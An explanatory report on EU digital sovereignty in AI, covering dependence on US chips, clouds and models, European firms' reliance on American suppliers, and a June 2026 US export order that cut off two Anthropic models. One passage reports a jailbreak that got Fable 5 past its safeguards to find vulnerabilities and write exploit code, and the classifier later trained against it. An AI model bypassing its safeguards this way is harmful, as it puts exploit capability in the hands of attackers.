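# Digital sovereignty and the EU as a buyer of frontier AI

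## What does digital sovereignty mean for AI?

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to decide how the digital technology it relies on is used and governed, and whether it remains available. The European debate began with data, telecoms networks and cloud storage. It has since expanded to include artificial intelligence, because companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models, and hospitals, ministries and firms in the European Union mostly buy access to them.

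Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) counts Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok among them. It calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The EU is a dependent state in this sense, though it is large and rich and often regulates technology invented elsewhere.

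### The technology and the institutions

Developers train a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its parameters, also called weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its answers. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Training a frontier model takes an enormous computing site, but inference can happen in any data centre that has suitable chips and a copy of the weights. An American model can therefore serve European users from a data centre in Europe.

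The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, directly or through a cloud company. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, and nobody can take the copy back. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, including risk assessment, testing, misuse filters, protection of the weights against theft, and incident reporting. They work differently for closed and open-weight models. A downloaded copy will at first refuse the requests its developer trained it to refuse, but it does not include the filters on the developer's own servers.

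The AI stack is everything that an AI service depends on. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, divides it into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) adopts the same division. Infrastructure here means data centres and the cloud services that rent them out. The "hyperscalers", chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate this business.

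The European Commission proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the national governments amend and adopt. The Commission also enforces some of them. Its AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many tasks and go into many products. Providers of "systemic-risk models", the GPAI models with the greatest capability or reach, have extra safety and security duties. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. When firms or governments outside the EU adopt its rules, scholars call this the Brussels effect.

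EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating states, buys and runs supercomputers. The EU also wants to support AI gigafactories, computing sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each. Member states keep sole responsibility for national security, and their ministries, agencies and hospitals do most of the public buying of technology.

### From self-sufficiency to a purchasing preference

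The sixteenth-century philosopher Jean Bodin used "sovereignty" to mean the ruler's authority to make final decisions. Today it usually means a state's independence from other states and its supreme power within its own territory. *Digital sovereignty* (Pohle and Thiel, 2020) traces how the idea came to apply to computer networks. In the 1990s many people expected the internet to make states matter less. But the market power of the big platforms and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of US surveillance gave governments reasons to reassert themselves.

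Pohle and Thiel sort the resulting claims by whose self-determination is at stake. Claims about the state lead to measures such as data localisation, which requires data to stay within a territory. Claims about the economy lead to projects such as Gaia-X, a Franco-German plan to link smaller European cloud companies through a shared standard. Claims about individuals lead to encryption and digital education. Pohle and Thiel conclude that digital sovereignty is a "discursive practice", a way of arguing for policies that has no settled legal content. It is convenient because hardly anyone will openly oppose it. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* classes the term among political "high-value words", which can make an agenda sound worthy without committing anyone to a promise that can be checked.

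Official definitions leave the meaning of digital sovereignty unsettled. The EU Member States' *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) describes it as an ability "to act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions", and states that this does not mean isolation or protectionism. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that this description overlooks what lawyers mean by sovereignty, which is the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law. The declaration does mention "setting and enforcing our own legal framework", so the objection is about emphasis, but it is useful because owning technology and having authority over other people's technology are different kinds of power.

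The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) names six dimensions: the power to enforce one's conditions, the skill to design and use technology, economic value created in Europe, protection of data, the ability to change supplier, and resilient infrastructure. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A government could cite the paper to support building a chip industry, or to support one of the measures it lists, choosing a software supplier whose top holding company has its headquarters in the EU.

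The EuroStack proposal is at the ambitious end of this range. It calls for a European capacity to provide every element of digital infrastructure, "from cables to cloud" in the words of *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026). *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost no country can be self-sufficient across the whole stack, because a few places control the choke points in minerals, chips, networks, models and talent. It treats sovereignty as a spectrum and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, spreads its purchases over several suppliers and partners, and makes sure its contracts and standards allow it to switch. The report discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both think tanks behind it, Brookings and CEPS. Its conclusion is also acceptable to those companies.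 However, Woodward and Rogoyski, at a British university, reach a similar conclusion. They think small and middle powers can achieve control over inference, deployment and data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

Digital sovereignty can mean something as modest as a preference in public purchasing. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 would make public authorities consider "Union added value" alongside price when they buy cloud and AI services, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The proposal never defines sovereignty, according to Szczepanski's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* (2026), though its four levels of assurance for cloud services come close to a working definition. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* lists these levels, which run from keeping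 data in Europe to full European development and control. Each government would decide how sensitive its own services are, so two countries could demand different levels for the same kind of hospital.

### Four meanings and one hospital

Digital sovereignty in AI can mean at least four distinct things. Secure access means that a model stays available even if its developer, or the developer's government, wants to withdraw it. Control over use and data means that the user decides what the model does and who sees the information that goes into it. Influence over safety means having a say in how the developer tests, restricts and secures the model. Home production means that European companies build the model, and perhaps also the chips and cloud services it runs on.

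Suppose a German hospital uses a closed American model to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters. It buys the service from a US hyperscaler, which runs the inference in Frankfurt. (Hospitals are a fair test. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, named them first among the services for which Europe "cannot afford to depend on others", in the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).)

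The hospital does not have secure access. The servers are in Germany, but the developer and the cloud company both answer to US law. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide. The explanatory text of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) identifies this kind of risk, in which a foreign actor's decision interrupts a service.

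The hospital has partial control over use and data. Doctors decide which tasks to give the model, the records stay on German soil, and EU data protection law applies to them. According to the same law proposal, however, the large cloud companies are subject to foreign laws "mandating data access and transfer". Those laws can apply to data in Frankfurt. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, meaning formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, which depends on being able to observe what a system is doing and act on it. The hospital's contract and European law give it some legal sovereignty. It has much less operational sovereignty, since its staff cannot look inside the data centre and may have little say over when the provider retires the model version they have tested.

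The hospital has almost no influence over the model's safety. It can check outputs and forbid certain uses, but it takes the model as the developer trained it. The EU holds whatever influence exists, because the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, wherever they built them. Home production amounts to little more than a building, its electricity and some technicians.

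If the hospital switches to an open-weight model on its own machines, no foreign government can turn off the copy, and the records need not leave the premises. But the hospital loses the developer's server-side filters, so it has to do more of the safety work itself, and it still had no part in training the model. It also needs enough hardware to run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026 as an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, many times what one high-end AI chip has. A smaller model would need less memory but be less capable. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, adds that a model on domestic servers may still depend on foreign chips, software tools or updates. The switch gives the hospital better access and more control over its data, but does not bring it closer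 to home production.

### A framework and a sales pitch

The most detailed attempt to organise these ideas is *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* (Moës, Lorente et al., 2026), from the think tank The Future Society. It starts from five "pillars", or reasons why a region might want sovereignty over frontier AI. The first is economic competitiveness, which means earning money from frontier AI. The second is resilience to shocks such as a ban on chip exports. The third is security and defence against adversaries who use AI. The fourth is European values, which concerns whether the systems that help decide on jobs, diagnoses and court cases respect privacy and human dignity. The fifth is foreign relations, which concerns whether Europe can set the terms on which it deals with other powers.

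Moës and colleagues cross these pillars with their own stack of five layers and 26 components. The Innovator's *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, an article about the report, lists the layers as foundational resources (minerals, electricity, water, land), hardware, software, data, and an "enabling environment" of talent, finance, governance and market conditions. Huang's list omits the last layer. Moës and colleagues include it because they think a state with its own chips and models would still lack meaningful sovereignty if it could not finance its companies or keep its researchers. Few countries would meet this standard.

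To use the framework, an official takes a policy, finds the components it touches and asks how it affects each pillar. Opening up health records for AI training might help competitiveness but weaken privacy and give foreign actors a new means of access. A gigafactory adds computing power, but if it runs on American chips and a hyperscaler's software, it may deepen the dependence it was meant to reduce. Moës, who also sits on the Commission's scientific panel on frontier AI, says in World Summit AI's *Europe's Real AI Sovereignty Playbook* (2026) that sovereignty means "keeping the ability to set our own terms", and that a step which helps competitiveness can harm resilience or security.

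This is a good reason to distrust any single score. According to Burwell and Propp, the Commission's 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework has public buyers rate a service on eight objectives and derives one number from the ratings. The Frankfurt hospital could not tell from that number alone whether its weak point was data or access. The five pillars also have a gap, at least for anyone whose main worry is dangerous models. Influence over how a developer makes a model safe is divided among security, values and foreign relations instead of having its own pillar.

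Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, are warier of the language of sovereignty. They observe that technology companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to governments, and these sellers can end up defining what "sovereign" means. The Innovator gives the example of Huang's tour of European capitals to promote "sovereign" infrastructure, which would combine Nvidia chips, Nvidia software and Nvidia-certified cloud partners. Yew and colleagues compare such deals with the twentieth-century concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive land rights in the Middle East, and with those rights a degree of territorial control that reduced the host state's own. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, because the oil companies came to obtain a resource, whereas AI companies offer one, though they may take data in return.

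Their evidence is historical and rhetorical, so it shows much more about how vendors use the word than about how buyers of sovereign clouds have fared. But Moës and colleagues, who support the sovereignty agenda, share their suspicion. They warn of "sovereignty washing", in which an American company keeps data in Europe to satisfy the rules while control stays abroad. A buyer can at least ask which of the four meanings a product delivers, since storing data in Frankfurt alone delivers only part of one.

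A buyer the size of the EU must also ask whether it can shape the safeguards on models that other countries build, and whether it can depend less on those countries for access. The Commission treats these questions separately, and writes in its cloud and AI proposal that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The EU could win stricter testing of American models and still lose access to them overnight. It could also fill a gigafactory with chips and have no say over the safety of the American model that the hospital in Frankfurt uses.

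## How much does the EU depend on foreign AI, layer by layer?

The EU relies on foreign suppliers at every layer of the AI stack. Published estimates of this dependence vary, mostly because some count the machines on European soil, whoever owns them, while others count the sales of European companies. If Microsoft opens a data centre in Dublin, the EU looks less dependent by a count of machines and more dependent by a count of sales.

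### Chips and computing power

Europe had around 10% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2013 and will probably have 8% in 2030, according to the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber's briefing *Sovereign Software on the Rise?!* (2026). The Commission forecasts 11.7% for 2030, but that is a share of the market, not of factory capacity. The EU's target was 20%. Both forecasts cover all kinds of chips, including cheap ones for cars and washing machines, so they overstate Europe's position in AI.

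Outside China, American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design nearly all the processors that train and run frontier models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed "sovereign AI" projects worldwide. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data to June 2026, lists Nvidia as the supplier for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The real share is probably higher, because some entries do not specify a chip. Europe's one dominant position in the chip supply chain is in the machines that make advanced chips, where the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly.

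Data centre capacity is usually measured by the electrical power that the sites can draw. In 2025 this was 11.9 gigawatts in the EU, 31.9 in China and 53.7 in the United States, about 4.5 times the EU's total, according to International Energy Agency figures reproduced by WKO. These figures cover ordinary data centres as well as AI sites. The US has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk (2026), but this count is less useful because a small server hall and a vast AI campus each count as one.

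The gap is much wider for AI computing alone. Moës and colleagues put American AI supercomputing capacity at about sixteen times the EU's. Consistent with this estimate, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in an essay that the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power and the US has 75%. Feng (2026) reported on the essay in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

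American data centres hold far more AI chips for their size than European ones. The US has 4.5 times Europe's data centre capacity in megawatts but 16 times its AI computing, which suggests that each American megawatt carries three to four times as much AI computing as a European one. This is only a rough guide, because the figures differ in date and coverage.

These figures all measure location, not ownership. Moës and colleagues also report that the EU hosts 15% of the world's hyperscale capacity, meaning the very largest sites. That share is higher than 5%, but American companies own much of the capacity. Draghi reports that most of the data centres now under construction in Europe serve large American technology companies.

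### Cloud, models and capital

European providers have held about 15% of Europe's cloud market by revenue since 2022, down from 29% in 2017, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 70%. European providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. These figures cover rented computing, platforms for software developers and privately hosted clouds, and they include the UK, one of the two largest national markets.

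European customers buy from the same three companies at about the same rate as everyone else. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the three took 67% of cloud spending worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Unlike American customers, however, Europeans are buying from suppliers that answer to a foreign government.

Interest in alternatives is growing. T-Systems, a German provider, says demand for its sovereign cloud services has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). In April the Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. That is at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of Europe's cloud spending. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission wants European providers to reach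 30% of the market by 2035, which would return them to their 2017 share.

European companies have a very small share of the model layer. According to CNAS, American and Chinese companies developed "virtually all" of the top models on a July 2026 leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. *How the EU became a digital colony* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that more than 80% of European chatbot users relied on ChatGPT in January 2026, while analysts put the market share of France's Mistral at around 2%. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, and that three-fifths of those foreign models are American.

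Capital is scarce as well. Schaefer cites a December 2025 report by RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, according to which the EU receives roughly 6% of the world's venture capital for AI. Some of that money is American, and the investors get ownership stakes in return. According to *The AI Gigafactory*, a policy article, American investors provide the vast majority of later-stage funding for European AI start-ups.

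However, investment is a poor guide to model quality. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), yet the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in early 2026. These investment figures leave out state money, which matters a lot in China. Even so, Europe's shortage of private capital cannot fully explain its shortage of models.

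### The case for leaving models to others

Given these numbers, many Europeans think the EU should let others build the models and earn its money on applications, the products that customers use, such as a legal assistant or a tool for building websites. The chief executive of SAP, the German business-software company, argued along these lines in 2025. Campanella (2025) did too in *What Europe's AI strategy should look like*, arguing that in a contest between great powers, using a technology at scale matters more than inventing it. Applications need little capital, and many of the internet's big winners, such as Booking.com and Netflix, were applications.

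Figures on use support this view better than the analogy with the internet does. WKO reproduces estimates that 43% of American workers use generative AI in 2026, compared with 35.6% in Sweden and the Netherlands, 31.5% in Germany and 25.6% in Italy. The gap is real but small compared with the sixteenfold gap in AI computing. Draghi cites a European Central Bank projection that rapid adoption would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Total factor productivity in Europe has barely grown since 2022.

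The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 promotes AI through eleven sectoral programmes, according to Open Future's *Purpose, Not Power* (2025). It draws €1 billion from existing funds, according to EU AI Policy Monitor's *EU launches strategy to foster ‘sovereign’ AI ecosystem*.

The most developed criticism comes from Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari, in a series written with the AI Now Institute, a research group. In *What Europe’s AI Market Actually Looks Like*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) propose starting from the companies and tracing who supplies whom and where the revenue goes. Most commentary starts instead from strategy documents and assesses whether Europe is meeting its targets. Kaltheuner and Saari doubt that having more European AI companies automatically makes Europe more independent.

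### Lovable, SAP and DeepL

Lovable, founded in Stockholm in 2023, lets people build a website or an app by describing it to a chatbot. It has raised $540 million, and investors value it at $6.6 billion. It passes its customers' prompts to models from Anthropic and Google rather than developing its own. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) recount in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* that in April 2026, images on X appeared to show that Anthropic had made an app builder inside its own chatbot, in effect a rival to Lovable's entire product. Weeks later, Anthropic launched a legal service that competes with Harvey, Legora and Robin AI, all of them customers for its models. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that Salesforce and Adobe had an easier time in earlier decades because their suppliers sold commodity inputs and had no plans to enter their markets.

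Lovable also has little control over what it pays. Anthropic recently moved from a flat rate to charging by use, which unsettled companies that build on its models. A provider can also change a model's behaviour, including its safeguards, without notice, so if Anthropic changes what its model refuses to do, Lovable's product changes too.

Some of Lovable's revenue leaves the EU to pay for models and cloud services. In June it announced a deal that should increase its use of Google's cloud fivefold. Google's investment arm led Lovable's latest funding round, and Google has a large stake in Anthropic, so it can profit from Lovable's growth in several ways. The Commission's statistics include more than 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, together worth €161 billion, but they classify each company by its headquarters and do not track its payments to suppliers.

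Kaltheuner and Saari establish that Lovable is exposed to its suppliers and that those suppliers have a motive to take advantage, but they do not show that Lovable has been harmed. They give no figure for the share of its revenue that goes to suppliers, and they do not show that it has lost customers to Anthropic.

SAP has much more protection than a start-up, because large companies already run their finances and supply chains on its software. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, interviewed by Schaefer, cites SAP's strength in the American market as an example of how Europe can make itself indispensable. Yet SAP's "OpenAI for Germany", which is labelled "sovereign", relies on an American developer's models and runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. SAP is one of the two largest European cloud providers, with 2% of the market, so if it needs Azure for this, a smaller company will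 struggle to do without an American cloud.

DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, trains its own models in a Swedish data centre, but in April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also use Amazon's cloud to process their texts. Until then it had processed those texts only on its own servers in Germany and Iceland, which was one of its selling points. Sifted's *Europe is a digital colony* (2026) quotes an apparent user who had chosen DeepL because "they were a German company, on German infrastructure, under German law".

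Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* that DeepL had little choice but to use a US cloud provider. Its multinational customers want the same fast service everywhere, and live voice translation would be too slow if it ran on a distant server in southern Sweden. Building its own data centres around the world would have put the company heavily in debt just before a planned stock market listing. Amazon's marketplace also lets businesses buy DeepL through a purchasing system they already use. Kaltheuner and Saari conclude that no European provider could have offered all this. They infer some of DeepL's motives, but their account fits the market figures.

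DeepL is nevertheless in a better position than Lovable. It owns its models, so it could in principle move them off Amazon's servers and accept slower service and fewer customers abroad. Lovable would have to switch to a different model.

### How adoption can deepen dependence

Suppose the EU helps a thousand hospitals pay for an AI assistant, and most choose one that runs on a closed American model. European cloud companies cannot host such models because the developers distribute them mainly through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which supply the developers with capital and computing. The subsidy therefore raises American sales, and some of the revenue helps train the next generation of models.

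European cloud companies could offer large open-weight models instead, but they would have to buy expensive chips first and hope for customers. The hyperscalers run less risk, since they can use spare chips for their own work. Kaltheuner and Saari found in June 2026 that the largest model at IONOS, a German provider, had last led the field in mid-2024. Scaleway, a French company, was furthest ahead, with a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025. A hospital that compares these with the latest American model chooses the American one, as earlier hospitals did.

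New European computing sites can also serve American demand. According to Draghi's essay, Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, sells most of its capacity to American buyers because they can sign the large long-term contracts that investors want. Draghi concludes that AI-driven growth will conflict with European sovereignty unless Europe controls some part of the value chain. Computing alone could bring in a lot of money. ECFR's *Tomorrow’s market today* calculates that electricity which cost $95 wholesale in 2025 could run enough of the newest AI chips to earn about $8,540 in rent at Amazon's list prices. Much of that revenue would go to Nvidia, because the owner still has to pay for the chips.

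Defenders of the application strategy reply that a company can switch models. Lovable already uses two suppliers, and firms such as the German start-up Langdock sell software that connects an application to several models at once. This protects a company if one supplier raises its prices or enters its market. It helps less if all suppliers raise prices. Kaltheuner and Saari expect them to, because they think providers now underprice their models to win customers, though competition or cheaper computing could prove this forecast wrong. Switching between American suppliers does not protect a company against a decision by the American government. A company that keeps its product compatible with every model may also have to forgo adjustments that would get the best out of any one of them.

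Proprietary data offers a different kind of protection. A policy brief from CSDS (2026), a Brussels research centre, points to healthcare, where Europe has high-quality datasets as well as industrial and regulatory strength. Draghi makes a similar case for health records and factory data. The argument is good for hospitals, manufacturers and SAP, which have data that a model developer cannot easily collect, but it applies much less to Lovable, whose advantages are its speed, design and existing users.

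The weakest argument against adoption is that money spent abroad is money lost. If the Frankfurt hospital pays €1 million a year for an American service and saves €3 million worth of doctors' time, it is €2 million better off, even if the whole fee leaves Europe. But the hospital also becomes harder to run without the service. Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario of European decline, separates these effects in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a debate with Kaltheuner moderated by Jahangir (2026). He uses "competitiveness" for the value a region creates and "sovereignty" for whether someone else can take that value away. Kaltheuner thinks this distinction is too narrow, because a region that earns little from the technology it uses is also dependent.

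Negele and Kaltheuner also disagree about why Europeans buy American. Negele thinks American clouds and models are better at the moment, and that more capital, easier hiring and a less fragmented European market would produce competitors. Kaltheuner says competition authorities in Britain, the US and the EU have found strong evidence that the big cloud companies abuse their position, though her article with Saari says only that authorities are investigating. Economic reform may be enough if Negele is right, but if Kaltheuner is right, new European companies will face the same barriers as the old ones until regulators remove them.

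Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, collected 22 cases from 2005 to 2025 in which European public bodies moved away from dominant software or announced that they would. In the early cases, they mostly cited cost or a wish to avoid being tied to one supplier, but since 2020 they have often cited digital sovereignty. Denmark's digital ministry, for example, chose the free office suite LibreOffice in 2025. Sarkar selected prominent cases rather than a representative sample, so they don't show how common switching is. Most also involved office software, which has had good free substitutes for years, whereas a hospital that gives up the best available AI model may have to accept worse answers.

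The conditions attached to public spending on AI adoption therefore partly determine whether it deepens dependence. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* finds little coordination between the EU's spending on infrastructure and its efforts to promote AI use. A grant could require hospitals to buy software that works with several models, or pay for an open-weight model on a European cloud where one is good enough for the task. Spending on European clouds would give IONOS and Scaleway some of the customers they need before they can risk buying more chips.

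## Can the EU be cut off from frontier models?

Yes. For almost three weeks in June 2026, nobody in the EU could use the two newest models from the US developer Anthropic, because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to block foreigners' access to them. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the order did not apply to other developers. It is less clear how long or broad a cut-off could be, or what would deter a US government from ordering another.

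### Anthropic picks its users

The first restriction of 2026 came from a company, Anthropic. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but would not sell it openly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. According to The Decoder, the core group was 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 unnamed organisations also got access. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked about Mythos, only Germany's BSI had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

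This mattered less for widely used software, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, European users get the fix too. But a European power company with its own specialised software had no such help.

In May OpenAI saw an opportunity and offered the Commission access to a new model, in a letter from George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led its talks with the EU. According to IAPP, Anthropic had declined the week before to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing around 1 June, which would make it the first EU body with access. The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when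 European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and would choose those partners together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for releasing models, and it makes no provision for allies.

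### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had lighter ones and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even one employed by Anthropic in California. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

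The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), carried by Dawn.

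Anthropic thought this was an overreaction. It says that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

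Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5 only, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" about its other partners, including the international ones.

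When Europeans regained access to Fable 5, it had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic had worked with the US government to train it. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The US government had thus used its control over access to change a frontier model's safeguards for every user in the world within three weeks, and the EU had no part in the decision.

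The episode also affected OpenAI. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. The broad launch was approved on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the Anthropic letter no developer could treat such a request as optional. The think tank is a fierce critic of the administration, but OpenAI's account of the launch supports its argument.

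The Trump administration reportedly finished its voluntary AI framework in early August and declined to publish it. European buyers therefore cannot read the rules that help determine when they will get the next closed American model. The framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, and only for defensive purposes. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that about 200 organisations, including NATO, were in Glasswing by then, and that ENISA did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos, did not get 5.1 either, according to an insider. OpenAI had already given ENISA its GPT-5.6-Cyber model and then gave it GPT-6 Astra, as Newman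 (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

### When is a prompt an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the detailed rules. BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to notify a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS has used such letters to stop sales to specific buyers that might be involved in programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security, but the Anthropic letter covered every foreign person in the world.

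Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide ban. The second provision seems poorly suited to cutting off ordinary EU companies, such as a Belgian insurer.

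The bigger novelty was treating the use of a model as an export. American law has long recognised "deemed exports". If an engineer in Texas gives controlled technology to an Iranian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as sending it to Iran. But the colleague has to receive the technology itself, such as a design or source code, whereas someone who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors doubt BIS already has it.

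The government's best reply concerns distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. If a Chinese laboratory can copy much of Fable 5's ability by asking it millions of questions, then access does transfer technology, though slowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished programs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was less sceptical and found the legal authority "plausible", though the facts were still unclear when he wrote.

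A court may never settle the point, because Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. In any case, a weak legal basis would do little to protect Europe. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but began removing access the same day.

The Biden administration had tried a more orderly approach. Its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its three tiers of countries: eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under arms embargoes got almost nothing, and all others faced caps on the computing power they could import. Allies in the middle tier objected strongly. In May 2025, when most of the rule's requirements had yet to apply, the Trump administration announced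 its repeal without issuing a replacement. (Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule.)

The Diffusion rule governed where copies of the weights could go, whereas the 2026 letter governed who could use the models. The older rule was also public, so a government that disliked its tier could read the criteria, lobby against them and plan around the caps. In June 2026, France was in the same position as Russia, and neither had any warning.

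### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed a theory of "weaponised interdependence", which Woodward and Rogoyski apply to this case. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were the messaging system that banks use for international payments and the infrastructure of the internet.

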